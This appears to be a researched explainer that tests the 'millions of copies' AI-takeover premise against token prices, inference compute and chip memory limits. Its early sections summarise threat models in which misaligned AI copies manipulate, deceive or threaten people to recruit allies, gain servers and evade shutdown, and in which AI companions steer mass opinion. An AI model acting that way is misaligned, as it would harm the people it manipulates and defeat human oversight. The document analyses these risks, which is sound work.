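# Could an AI hold millions of persuasive conversations at once? Compute, cost and access limits

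## What is the "millions of copies" premise, and which arguments depend on it?

The "millions of copies" premise is the claim that whoever trains one capable AI system can then run millions of copies of it at once. Writers on AI risk use it to argue that misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their makers did not intend) could overpower humanity because there would be so many of them, even if no single system were much cleverer than a person. Persuasion is one of the routes they describe. A human agitator can talk to only one person or one crowd at a time, while enough copies of a model could hold a separate, tailored conversation with everyone in the crowd.

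The systems in question are mostly language models, which read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers and takes an enormous amount of computing. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so many conversations can use the same weights at the same time. A copy, or instance, is one running thread of the model with its own text, which includes its instructions, the dialogue so far and perhaps some notes on the person. The word "copy" is slightly misleading, because starting another one usually means finding room for one more thread on chips that already hold the weights, and seldom means duplicating a machine or even the file.

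The premise's large numbers come from the fact that training a leading model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the developer's chips are available to run many copies at once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, calls the number of copies a key parameter for AI governance because it determines how large an impact a new model can have as soon as it is ready.

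### Winning by population

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the premise in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI could defeat humanity even without a superintelligence, the AI far beyond any human mind that much earlier writing had imagined. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems want to do this and coordinate with each other.

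Karnofsky starts from a single AI system that can do roughly anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it costs far more than running it, so its developer can use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies earn money to rent more hardware, and some of them research ways to run more copies on the same chips. The population might then reach billions. Karnofsky thinks this is most of what one needs to know, because a population with human-like skills that is about as large as humanity and aims to disempower it is a civilization-scale problem.

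The arithmetic is in a footnote. It uses FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. Karnofsky assumes that training takes about 10^30 FLOP (a one followed by thirty zeros) and that one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first by the second gives the running time that the same computing effort would buy:

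10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Over one year, that is about 300 million copies running continuously. Karnofsky says this is over a thousand times the number of employees at Intel or Google, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The division gives a total running time, summed across all copies, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the chips are. If the training run lasted a year, the same chips could run about 320 million copies at once. If the developer completed the run in 100 days on a larger cluster, that cluster could run nearly 1.2 billion (own arithmetic). Both figures assume that chips are as efficient when running conversations as when training the model.

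Karnofsky took both inputs, neither of which is a measurement, from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which used the human brain as a reference point to estimate when a developer might be able to afford "transformative AI". A guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI says Cotra defines a transformative model as one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if someone ran many copies of it. The definition therefore assumes many copies before any calculation. Cotra measures the compute needed to run such a model per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second, which for reading is three or four words. Each copy in Karnofsky's calculation therefore works at human speed.

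Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run the model, 10^14, is low. He describes it as about a tenth of the report's central estimate, which fits Cotra's figure for the brain, 10^15. Her central figure for the model itself is 10^16, a hundred times his, because she added a factor of ten to allow for how sophisticated AI designs seemed in 2020. His figure for training compute is also low, at about the 30th percentile of what she thought necessary if a model could learn from short tasks. The first choice raises the estimated number of copies and the second lowers it, and the table shows by how much (own arithmetic, apart from the first row).

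| Training cost (FLOP) | Running cost (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | about 300 million |
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^15 (Cotra, brain) | about 32 million |
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^16 (Cotra, model) | about 3 million |
| 10^32 (Cotra's median, short tasks) | 10^16 (Cotra, model) | about 300 million |
| 3 × 10^34 (Cotra's median, medium-length tasks) | 10^16 (Cotra, model) | about 95 billion |

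Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions would make his number larger, and the last row of the table supports this, because a training run that uses more compute leaves more hardware free afterwards. But combining his estimate of training compute with her estimate of the compute needed to run each copy gives about three million copies, a workforce somewhat larger than the US military. "Millions of copies" can therefore mean anything from about three million to several times the world's population.

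The date attached to these inputs, around 2036, is also outdated. In 2025 John Crox compared a related forecast by Tom Davidson with data from the years since 2020. He found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated how fast effective compute would grow each year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Faster growth brings the date closer but does not by itself change the ratio of training cost to running cost, on which the copy count depends. Karnofsky never relied heavily on the method. In a separate Cold Takes post he rated it below simpler kinds of forecast, partly because it has so little history, though he still thought it the best guess available.

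Readers of the Cold Takes cross-post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a developer that rents its computers and spends 99% of its budget on training would have little left to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that a developer with twice the training budget could run a huge number of them. He argued that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably put up as much again once it had worked, and that computing would soon get cheaper anyway. That seems plausible, but it depends on what investors would do. The funding question would be moot if the developer already owned its hardware instead of renting it by the hour.

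More recently, *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, included the premise in its definition of "powerful AI". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops and runs the Claude models. He writes that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it, and that this number matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or together, and he calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

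Amodei's millions and Karnofsky's hundreds of millions are closer than they look, because three million instances at 100 times human speed would do as much work as 300 million at human speed (own arithmetic). Amodei's figures are loose, though. To illustrate the danger, he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people. Shortly afterwards, he says in a single sentence that they operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that they take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. These are orders of magnitude meant to convey a situation rather than to plan capacity.

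Ord accepts the "millions" as a starting point and shows how the number could shrink. Developers can get better answers from a model by letting it do more computing on each task. If they use a hundred times more inference per task to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The premise therefore depends partly on how much computing each copy needs, and a persuasive chat may need less than a hard proof.

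### Where persuasion comes in

In Karnofsky's account, persuasion is one way for the copies to get property and machines that are safe from shutdown. They need these because humans can switch off the company servers they run on. Karnofsky imagines AI systems recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or honest promises of good treatment once the AI systems are in charge. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities have little to notice. He adds that threats might win over a few people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AI systems.

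Having many copies matters here because it allows many attempts, even if the copies don't talk to every citizen. Suppose a recruiter of ordinary skill wins over one person in a thousand. Working alone, he would probably give up. A million copies with the same success rate, approaching one person each, would gain a thousand allies (an illustrative rate, own arithmetic). The other 999,000 people would have turned down a strange proposal from a machine, and some of them would tell others. Karnofsky expects warning signs of this sort but doubts they would be enough to stop a takeover, since in civil wars and revolutions people go from not fighting to fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance of winning.

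He also describes a case that hardly needs the premise, in which cautious humans run only a few human-level systems. One of them breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few allies and starts earning money. The allies then rent more and more machines, which to an outsider might look like a trading firm expanding. The persuasion happens early, when a handful of successful conversations would be enough, and the large population of copies comes only at the end.

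An older argument relies on how persuasive an AI is, not on how many conversations it can hold. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, hacking, strategizing, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that an AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people toward the actions it wants. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that persuasive might talk its way out of a sealed computer, and Bostrom thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough for it to carry on from there. It would have little use for a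 million conversations, whereas Karnofsky's copies need them because they are only about as persuasive as capable people.

A third argument, mainly about human rulers, depends most on mass conversation. Amodei worries that a government could give people AI companions that get to know them and shape their opinions over months or years. He thinks much more powerful versions of today's models could probably persuade many people, perhaps most, to adopt any ideology the operator chose. He says AI companies could misuse their own products in the same way, since some already have contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. Such a program would require lasting conversations with a large share of a population. If the premise failed, this argument would be weakened the most, Karnofsky's main scenario would lose some of its recruiting power, and Bostrom's would be almost unaffected.

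### Four quantities in one phrase

"Millions of copies" can mean at least four different things, and a number that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

A model that is producing text for a million people at the same instant is running a million active streams, which take up the chips' capacity. The number of open conversations will be larger, because at any given moment the model is idle in most of them while people read and type. Cotra puts average reading speed at about four words a second, conversational speech at about two and a half, and good typing at slightly more than one. If the model writes 150 words and the person reads them and types 30 words back, the person takes a little over a minute. A model that writes at ten times the speed of speech takes six seconds. A million active streams would then support about 12 million simultaneous conversations, or over 110 million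 at a hundred times the speed of speech (own arithmetic).

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working time. Karnofsky's 300 million are human-equivalent workers, so he can compare them with Google's staff. Ord treats number and speed as interchangeable here, since running a hundredth as many copies reduces the daily work by as much as running each copy a hundred times slower. That is reasonable for research, but in a conversation the other person sets the pace. A faster model can talk to more people, but it cannot persuade any one of them faster than that person can read and reply. Converting between workers and conversations requires an assumption about how much work one conversation takes, and none of the arguments above includes one.

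The last quantity is the number of people actually persuaded, which the amount of hardware does not determine. If each of those 12 million conversations lasted 20 minutes and a new one always followed, the model would hold about 860 million a day (own arithmetic), more than one for every ten people alive. It would probably run out of people who want to talk long before reaching that number, and anywhere from none to all of the people who did talk might leave with their opinions unchanged.

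The persuasion version of the argument works only if several conditions all hold. Enough chips must exist to run the conversations. Someone has to pay for them, or the AI has to earn or steal the money, and it has to use the chips without their owners noticing and cutting it off. A model that can run on those chips in such numbers must also be persuasive enough, and it might not be if only the largest and slowest models are. People have to enter the conversations and stay in them. Finally, changing people's minds has to get the AI something it can use, such as servers, money, votes or obedience. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a proportionate gain in power, and the same objection can be made about a large gain in the number of conversations.

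## What does one persuasive conversation cost to run?

AI companies charge outside customers by the token, and the text a model writes (output) has a higher price than the text it takes in (input). The cost of a conversation therefore depends on how much each side writes, and several persuasion experiments recorded those amounts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders argue for positions on British policy in text chats. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns, each consisting of a message from the person and a reply. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words. At three quarters of a word per token, the model's output comes to:

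6 replies × 294 words ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 2,350 tokens.

Over 14 minutes, that is 2.8 tokens per second (own arithmetic), far slower than a model can write. The rate is rough because the 14 minutes also covers chats with human persuaders, and the debaters among them needed about a minute and a half for each reply. Chats with the AI may have taken less time, but that wouldn't change the cost, since customers pay per token.

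Other persuasive chatbots wrote much less. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments at Yale in which the chatbot wrote a median of 258 words per conversation in the first and 281 in the second. The Yale chatbot therefore wrote about as much in five turns as the newer systems wrote in one reply. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. The Yale team told its chatbot to listen, build rapport and keep to an eighth-grade reading level, while Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to supply information.

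A persuader could save money by copying the Yale style, but might lose some of the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI's replies to about 51 words each and made it write at human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. The calculations below use the longer conversation.

### Why input costs money too

Before each reply, the software has to send the model its instructions and the whole conversation so far, because the model's weights don't store it. The first message therefore goes through the model six times in a six-turn conversation.

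Suppose the instructions take up 500 tokens and each message from the person takes 30, which is about what participants typed in the second Yale experiment. Each reply from the model is 392 tokens. The model then takes in 530 tokens before its first reply, and 422 more each time after that, until it takes in 2,640 before the sixth. The total is:

6 × (530 + 2,640) ÷ 2 ≈ 9,500 input tokens (own arithmetic).

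Input is thus four times output, and it grows faster than the length of the conversation. At ten turns, the most the experiment allowed, output would be two thirds higher, while input would be two and a half times as high, at about 24,300 tokens.

Providers reduce this cost by caching the intermediate results from text the model has already processed (the KV cache) and charging much less to reuse them. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists storing new text for five minutes at 25% more than ordinary input, and reading it back at a small fraction of the ordinary price. In the six-turn conversation, about 2,640 input tokens are new and the other 6,870 are repeats. A person who replies every two minutes or so is well within the five-minute limit.

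### The price at current rates

A conversation costs the most on a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market. In November, Anthropic's top general model, Fable 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At those prices, the output of one conversation costs 9.4 cents and the input costs 7.6 cents, or 2.8 cents with caching. OpenAI charges the same $8 and $40 for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. Its everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs a quarter as much.

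Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, can be cheaper still. In May 2026 the most capable of them on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that a $300 token budget would buy a daily output of about 5 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi, which makes Kimi about a fifth of the price. Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from eesel, which sells automated customer support. At those rates, the conversation would cost 10.6 cents on Opus 4.7 without caching. It would cost about 2 cents on Kimi if the same price ratio holds for a chat.

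The table applies these prices to the same conversation (own arithmetic), assuming that providers will cache text this short and that OpenAI charges nothing extra to store it.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One conversation, no caching | One conversation, cached | One million, cached | 100 million, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 17 cents | 12 cents | $122,000 | $12.2 million |
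| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 8.5 cents | 6.2 cents | $62,000 | $6.2 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 4.3 cents | 2.9 cents | $29,000 | $2.9 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 2.1 cents | 1.6 cents | $16,000 | $1.6 million |
| Kimi K2.6 (May 2026) | a fifth of Opus 4.7 | about 2 cents | under 2 cents | under $20,000 | under $2 million |

A hundred million conversations would thus cost between $2 million and $17 million. Even the low end may be too high. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that American companies paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September. At that rate, all 11,900 tokens of the conversation would cost less than a cent. But business use probably involves more cached input than a chat does, so the average may understate what a chat would cost.

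Human persuaders cost far more. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the ordinary people in their study £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes, and the professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for the same time (own arithmetic). A hundred million conversations at the lower wage would cost £280 million, not counting the cost of finding, training and supervising the workers. The AI figures also leave out the cost of finding people to talk to.

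### What raises the bill

These cost estimates assume a model that answers immediately and knows nothing about the person it is talking to. The manipulation described in the takeover arguments would probably involve more than that, and Amodei's AI companions would have to remember the person between chats.

Hidden reasoning is the easiest added cost to overlook. Many models can write out their reasoning before they reply, and eesel notes that Anthropic bills this text as output even though it is not part of the reply. A thousand tokens of reasoning before each reply would triple the price of the conversation with Fable 5.2, and heavy reasoning can cost far more. Franzen reports that the average task on a programming test cost $6.72 with Fable 5.2 at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at "Max", although the price per token was the same. A conversation about tax policy presumably needs less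 reasoning than these programming tasks.

Researching the person adds a one-off cost. Anthropic charges one cent per web search and estimates that an average web page takes up 2,500 tokens. Running five searches, reading ten pages and condensing them into 500 tokens of notes would cost more than the conversation itself. The persuader could reduce this cost by using a cheaper model for the reading, or by doing it in advance through Anthropic's batch service, which halves the token price for work that can wait.

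The cost of memory depends on how the operator stores it. The operator can send the model every earlier conversation in full. After a month of daily chats with one person, those transcripts come to about 73,000 tokens, and the model has to process them all again because the previous day's cache will have expired. A cheaper option is to send a summary of perhaps 1,000 tokens, which the model rewrites after each conversation.

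The next table shows what each addition does to the price of one cached conversation (own arithmetic).

| Addition | Assumption | Fable 5.2 (12 cents before additions) | Haiku 4.5 (1.6 cents before additions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | 1,000 tokens before each reply | +24 cents | +3 cents |
| Research on the person | 5 searches, 10 web pages, 500 tokens of notes | +28 cents, once per person | +8 cents, once per person |
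| Memory, full transcripts | 30th daily conversation | +81 cents | +13 cents |
| Memory, summary | 1,000 tokens, rewritten each time | +6 cents | +1 cent |
| Voice | Same words, spoken | separate charge for audio | separate charge for audio |

Voice needs either a model that handles sound directly or extra software to turn speech into text and back, and the price depends on the system. Voice also limits how much the model can say. At two and a half words a second, the six replies would take nearly 12 minutes to speak, leaving the person about two of the original 14 minutes. A spoken conversation of the same length would have to contain fewer words, which could make it less persuasive if Hackenburg and colleagues are right that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it supplies.

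A first conversation with reasoning, research and a summary would cost about 70 cents on Fable 5.2 and 13 cents on Haiku 4.5. The total becomes large only when the conversations continue. A daily chat with a summary but no hidden reasoning would cost about $65 per person per year on Fable 5.2, or $6.5 billion for 100 million people. On Haiku 4.5 it would cost about $8.50 per person, or $850 million (own arithmetic). The takeover scenario that relies on lasting companionship is therefore hundreds of times more expensive than a single round of chats, though a government could afford it.

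### How fast the price is falling

All of these figures will soon be out of date. *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on each of five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell faster for mathematics than for games. For any given score, the cost fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached that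 score, and by 32% a quarter two years later.

If the same trend held for persuasion, a conversation as good as today's 12-cent one would cost about a cent next year, but there are reasons to expect a smaller drop. None of the five benchmarks tests persuasion. A newer model can also become cheaper on an exam by using fewer tokens to reach the answer, whereas a model that persuades by supplying information still has to write that information out. Only the part of the decline that comes from lower token prices would carry over in full.

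Other studies have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built an index from about 21,000 listed prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving each year. This is slower than Epoch AI's thirteenfold fall, probably in part because Zhu tracks prices across the market, while Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. But leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moved Zhu's estimate by 0.49 log points a year.

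Zhu found that the listed price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year. Buyers save mostly by switching to a newer or smaller model that does the same job. Someone who always wants the best model saves much less, because they are paying for more ability with each switch. The price of Anthropic's Opus line stayed at $5 and $25 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, according to eesel, although the models improved. Top prices sometimes fall, and both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per token than the models they replaced.

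Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, which would also explain why prices fall fastest at first. Nils Lehr, a reader of their post, noted that investors have been covering large losses at AI companies, so some of the price decline may come from a subsidy that could end.

A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. That may be changing. According to Hardwareluxx, OpenAI says both of its GPT-6.2 models write fewer output tokens than their predecessors. Growth in token use would mostly not affect a persuasive chat with no hidden reasoning.

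A chip shortage could raise the price of the best models. Epoch AI warned in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing about three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. It expected a shortage to make frontier models more expensive while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. A persuader could mostly avoid the increase if a model as capable as last year's were good enough, but would otherwise have to outbid companies that use the newest model to write software.

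## How many conversations can a given set of chips hold at once?

The number of conversations that can run at the same time depends on how fast the chips process text and how much memory each open conversation takes up. The price of a conversation doesn't show this number. Speed and memory use both depend on how a language model produces a reply, which happens in two stages.

In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all the tokens in its context, the text available to it, in parallel. For each token, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The chips store these lists in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the text for every token it writes.

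In the second stage, decode, the model writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips read the model's weights and the conversation's KV cache from memory, do fairly little arithmetic, and add the new token's key and value to the cache.

During prefill, the chips fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens, so their speed depends on how fast they can do arithmetic. During decode, they fetch the same weights to write a single token and spend most of the time moving data, so their speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can travel from memory to the arithmetic units each second.

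Batching eases the second bottleneck. When the chips process many conversations in one pass, they fetch the weights once and use them to generate the next token of every reply. They still have to fetch a separate KV cache for each conversation.

### A model of one rack

Epoch AI modeled this process in the May 2026 analysis that warned of a chip shortage. It used Kimi K2.6 running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 NVIDIA chips. Kimi has a trillion weights but is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. At half a byte each, the trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, can move 576 terabytes a second, and can do 720 quadrillion operations a second at the precision Kimi uses for its weights. Each request in the main example has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

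The model assumes that arithmetic and data movement overlap, so that the slower of the two determines how long a stage takes:

time = the larger of (time for arithmetic, time for moving data).

The arithmetic for each token is:

operations = 2 × active weights + 2 × (key length + value length) × context length × heads × layers.

The first term is one multiplication and one addition for each active weight. The second is the computation for attention, the mechanism that lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Heads are the units in each layer that do this in parallel.

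For Kimi, the first term comes to 64 billion operations per token, so 8,000 tokens take the rack about 0.7 milliseconds (own arithmetic). With attention included, Epoch AI's total is about one millisecond per request. Prefill for a batch of B people therefore takes about B milliseconds of arithmetic. Moving the data takes 0.9 + 0.0005B milliseconds, which is less than the arithmetic takes at every batch size.

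For decode, the size of the cache matters:

cache size = cache entries per token × layers × bytes per entry × context length × B.

Halfway through the reply, the context is 8,500 tokens long and one person's cache takes up about 265 MiB, or 278 megabytes. The chips have to fetch the weights and everyone's cache for each of the 1,000 output tokens:

1,000 × (500 GB + 265 MiB × B) ÷ 576 TB per second ≈ 868 + 0.5B milliseconds.

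The arithmetic units would sit idle for much of that time, so operators use chunked prefill, in which the chips start reading the next batch of requests while they write replies to the current one. A batch then takes roughly 1.5B milliseconds of arithmetic or 869 + 0.5B milliseconds of data movement, whichever is longer. The two times are equal when B is about 870. The table shows the formula's results for different batch sizes (own arithmetic).

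| Active streams | Time to finish the batch | Tokens per second for each person | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 seconds | 133 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 seconds | 35 | 667,000 |

Beyond 870 active streams, the rack's total output stops rising, but it can still serve more people if each accepts a slower reply. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users will tolerate. The 870 figure is approximate because the analysis gives the time for decode arithmetic as 0.3B milliseconds in one place but uses 0.5B in the sum. Using 0.3B would raise the figure to about 1,090 (own arithmetic).

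Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass through the weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed for a given batch but multiplies overall output by only 1.6 to 2, since it doesn't speed up prefill. The technique doesn't help once arithmetic is the bottleneck, so it mostly lets a rack reach its maximum output with a smaller batch.

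Real chips fall short of these ideal figures. To find out by how much, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, from a public database called InferenceX. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These corrections lower the estimate for one rack to about 400,000 output tokens a second, or 400 replies a second at 1,000 tokens each. The fit is less reliable for a full rack because even the largest test runs used far fewer chips.

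### From active streams to open conversations

Because people spend most of a chat reading and typing, a rack can hold several times as many open conversations as active streams.

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, connects the two. The average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If ten customers enter a shop every minute and each stays for six minutes, the shop has 60 customers in it on average. The law holds whether they arrive evenly or in clumps, as long as the averages are steady.

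The median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment, six turns in 14 minutes, works out at one reply every 140 seconds. Keeping a million of these conversations open would mean starting about 1,190 new ones every second. The replies come faster:

1,000,000 conversations ÷ 140 seconds ≈ 7,100 requests per second.

At 400 requests per rack per second, that takes about 18 racks, or 1,300 chips (own arithmetic).

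Little's law also gives the number of active streams. At 35 tokens a second, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 29 seconds to write, so about 204,000 of the million conversations, or one in five, would be active at any moment. The experiment's shorter replies, at about 392 tokens, would take 11 seconds, so one conversation in twelve would be active (own arithmetic).

In a test of Kimi K3 on NVIDIA servers, OpenZeka uses the same law for planning: the number of users equals the number of active requests multiplied by (1 + pause ÷ response time). It assumes that people pause for 45 seconds to read and write. That seems short for reading nearly 300 words about public policy, but people may skim. With a 45-second pause, each person would get a reply about every 74 seconds, and a million conversations would need 34 racks instead of 18 (own arithmetic).

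On the other hand, the requests in this calculation are much larger than those in the experiment. The six-turn conversation priced earlier has an average input of about 1,600 tokens per reply, so each request involves about a fifth as many tokens as Epoch AI's. If the computing work fell in proportion, four racks would be enough (own arithmetic). The larger request leaves room for notes on the person, a record of past conversations and some hidden reasoning.

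### Do the caches fit in memory?

An operator also has to decide what to do with a conversation's KV cache while the person is reading. If the cache stays in the chips' memory, the model can pick up where it left off. After the weights take their 500 gigabytes, a rack has 12.9 terabytes left:

12.9 TB ÷ 278 MB ≈ 46,000 contexts per rack.

A million contexts would therefore fill about 22 racks, or 1,600 chips (own arithmetic). This estimate is slightly low, because the chips also need some working space and may store more than one copy of some weights.

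The estimates of 18 racks for computing and 22 for memory assume different ways of running the service. In the first, the model rereads all 8,000 tokens before every reply, so the operator can delete each cache once the reply is finished. The 204,000 active conversations would then need the memory of only four or five racks. In the second, the operator keeps every cache and the model reads only the newest message. This would eliminate most of the prefill, which accounts for two thirds of the arithmetic in Epoch AI's calculation, and leave the chips with computing power to spare.

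Longer contexts change the result far more. The next table repeats both calculations for the other request sizes Epoch AI modeled (own arithmetic). It assumes a GB200 rack slows by the same factor as the combined fleet of GB200 and GB300 racks in Epoch AI's analysis.

| Input per request | Requests per rack per second | Racks, reading everything again | Cache per conversation | Racks, keeping every cache |
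|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 400 | 18 | 0.28 GB | 22 |
| 25,000 tokens | 120 | 60 | 0.83 GB | 65 |
| 128,000 tokens | 10 | about 700 | 4.2 GB | about 330 |

A request of 128,000 tokens has 16 times as much input as one of 8,000, but the rack handles only a fortieth as many requests at that length. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work of attention grows with the square of the length. Reprocessing all the input would take about 700 racks, or 50,000 chips, while keeping the caches takes less than half as many.

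Even the figure of 700 racks may be too low. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports up to 226 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek R1 with 128,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. The older GB200 reached about two thirds of that, or roughly 10,600 tokens a second for a full rack (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's figure for the same rack works out at 10,000, but that is for requests with only 1,000 tokens of output, so the model would have to process a long context about eight times as often to produce the same amount of text.

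An AI companion's context would reach this size if it kept months of full transcripts, but would stay in the range of the table's first row if it kept a short summary instead.

### Moving caches out of chip memory

A conversation's cache can be moved out of the chips' own memory while the person is reading. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes three levels of storage: the fast memory attached to the chips, the server's ordinary memory, and disks. Each level is slower and larger than the one before. A cache can move down when space runs out and back up when the person replies.

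For ordinary chats, disks look sufficient. A million caches of 278 megabytes take up 278 terabytes. If 7,100 people reply each second and 18 racks share the work, each rack has to load about 110 gigabytes a second. A fast solid-state drive reads around 7 gigabytes a second, so 16 drives per rack could keep up (own arithmetic). The operator could also start loading a person's cache when they begin typing.

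DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, has run a public service this way. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, when the service received 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them already cached on disk. NVIDIA's setup guide *Kimi-K2.6* assumes 70% reuse for chat with that model, and its configuration moves caches to the server's ordinary memory. The six-turn conversation priced earlier has a similar share of repeated input, 72% (own arithmetic).

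Moving caches has limits, though. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra tested this with long programming sessions in *AgentX* (2026). On a server with B300 chips, which have 50% more memory than the older B200, 91% of the input was already in chip memory with 384 sessions running. On a B200 server with 196 sessions, the share fell to 73%, and the server's ordinary memory supplied nearly another 20%. Older H200 chips relied so heavily on ordinary memory that delays became unreasonable as users were added, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The programming sessions had a median input of 88,000 tokens and hardly any pauses for reading. A service for people would strain the system less, because there would be a minute or more between messages to move each cache.

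### How the estimate compares with real tests

Epoch AI's estimate of 400 requests per rack per second is higher than testers have measured. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs InferenceX, reports a peak of 12,587 tokens a second per GB200 chip, counting both input and output, for requests with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. If all 72 chips in a rack sustained that rate, the rack would handle about 98 requests a second, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate, and a million conversations would need about 73 racks, or 5,200 chips (own arithmetic).

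Part of the gap comes from the test's software, which did not use speculative decoding. Tuning and Epoch AI's extrapolation to a full rack may each explain some of the rest. The measured rate seems safer for planning, and it still puts the total at several thousand chips.

Figures from DeepSeek's service provide a check from everyday use. On that February day, the service produced 168 billion output tokens on an average of 1,814 older H800 chips, or about 1.9 million tokens a second. At the reported speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second for each reply, that implies roughly 93,000 replies being generated at once. Conversations like those in the persuasion experiment need only 2.8 output tokens a second on average, so the same output could have supported about 700,000 of them (own arithmetic), or about 270,000 with replies of 1,000 tokens. The service's average context was about 5,000 tokens, longer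 than the experiment's.

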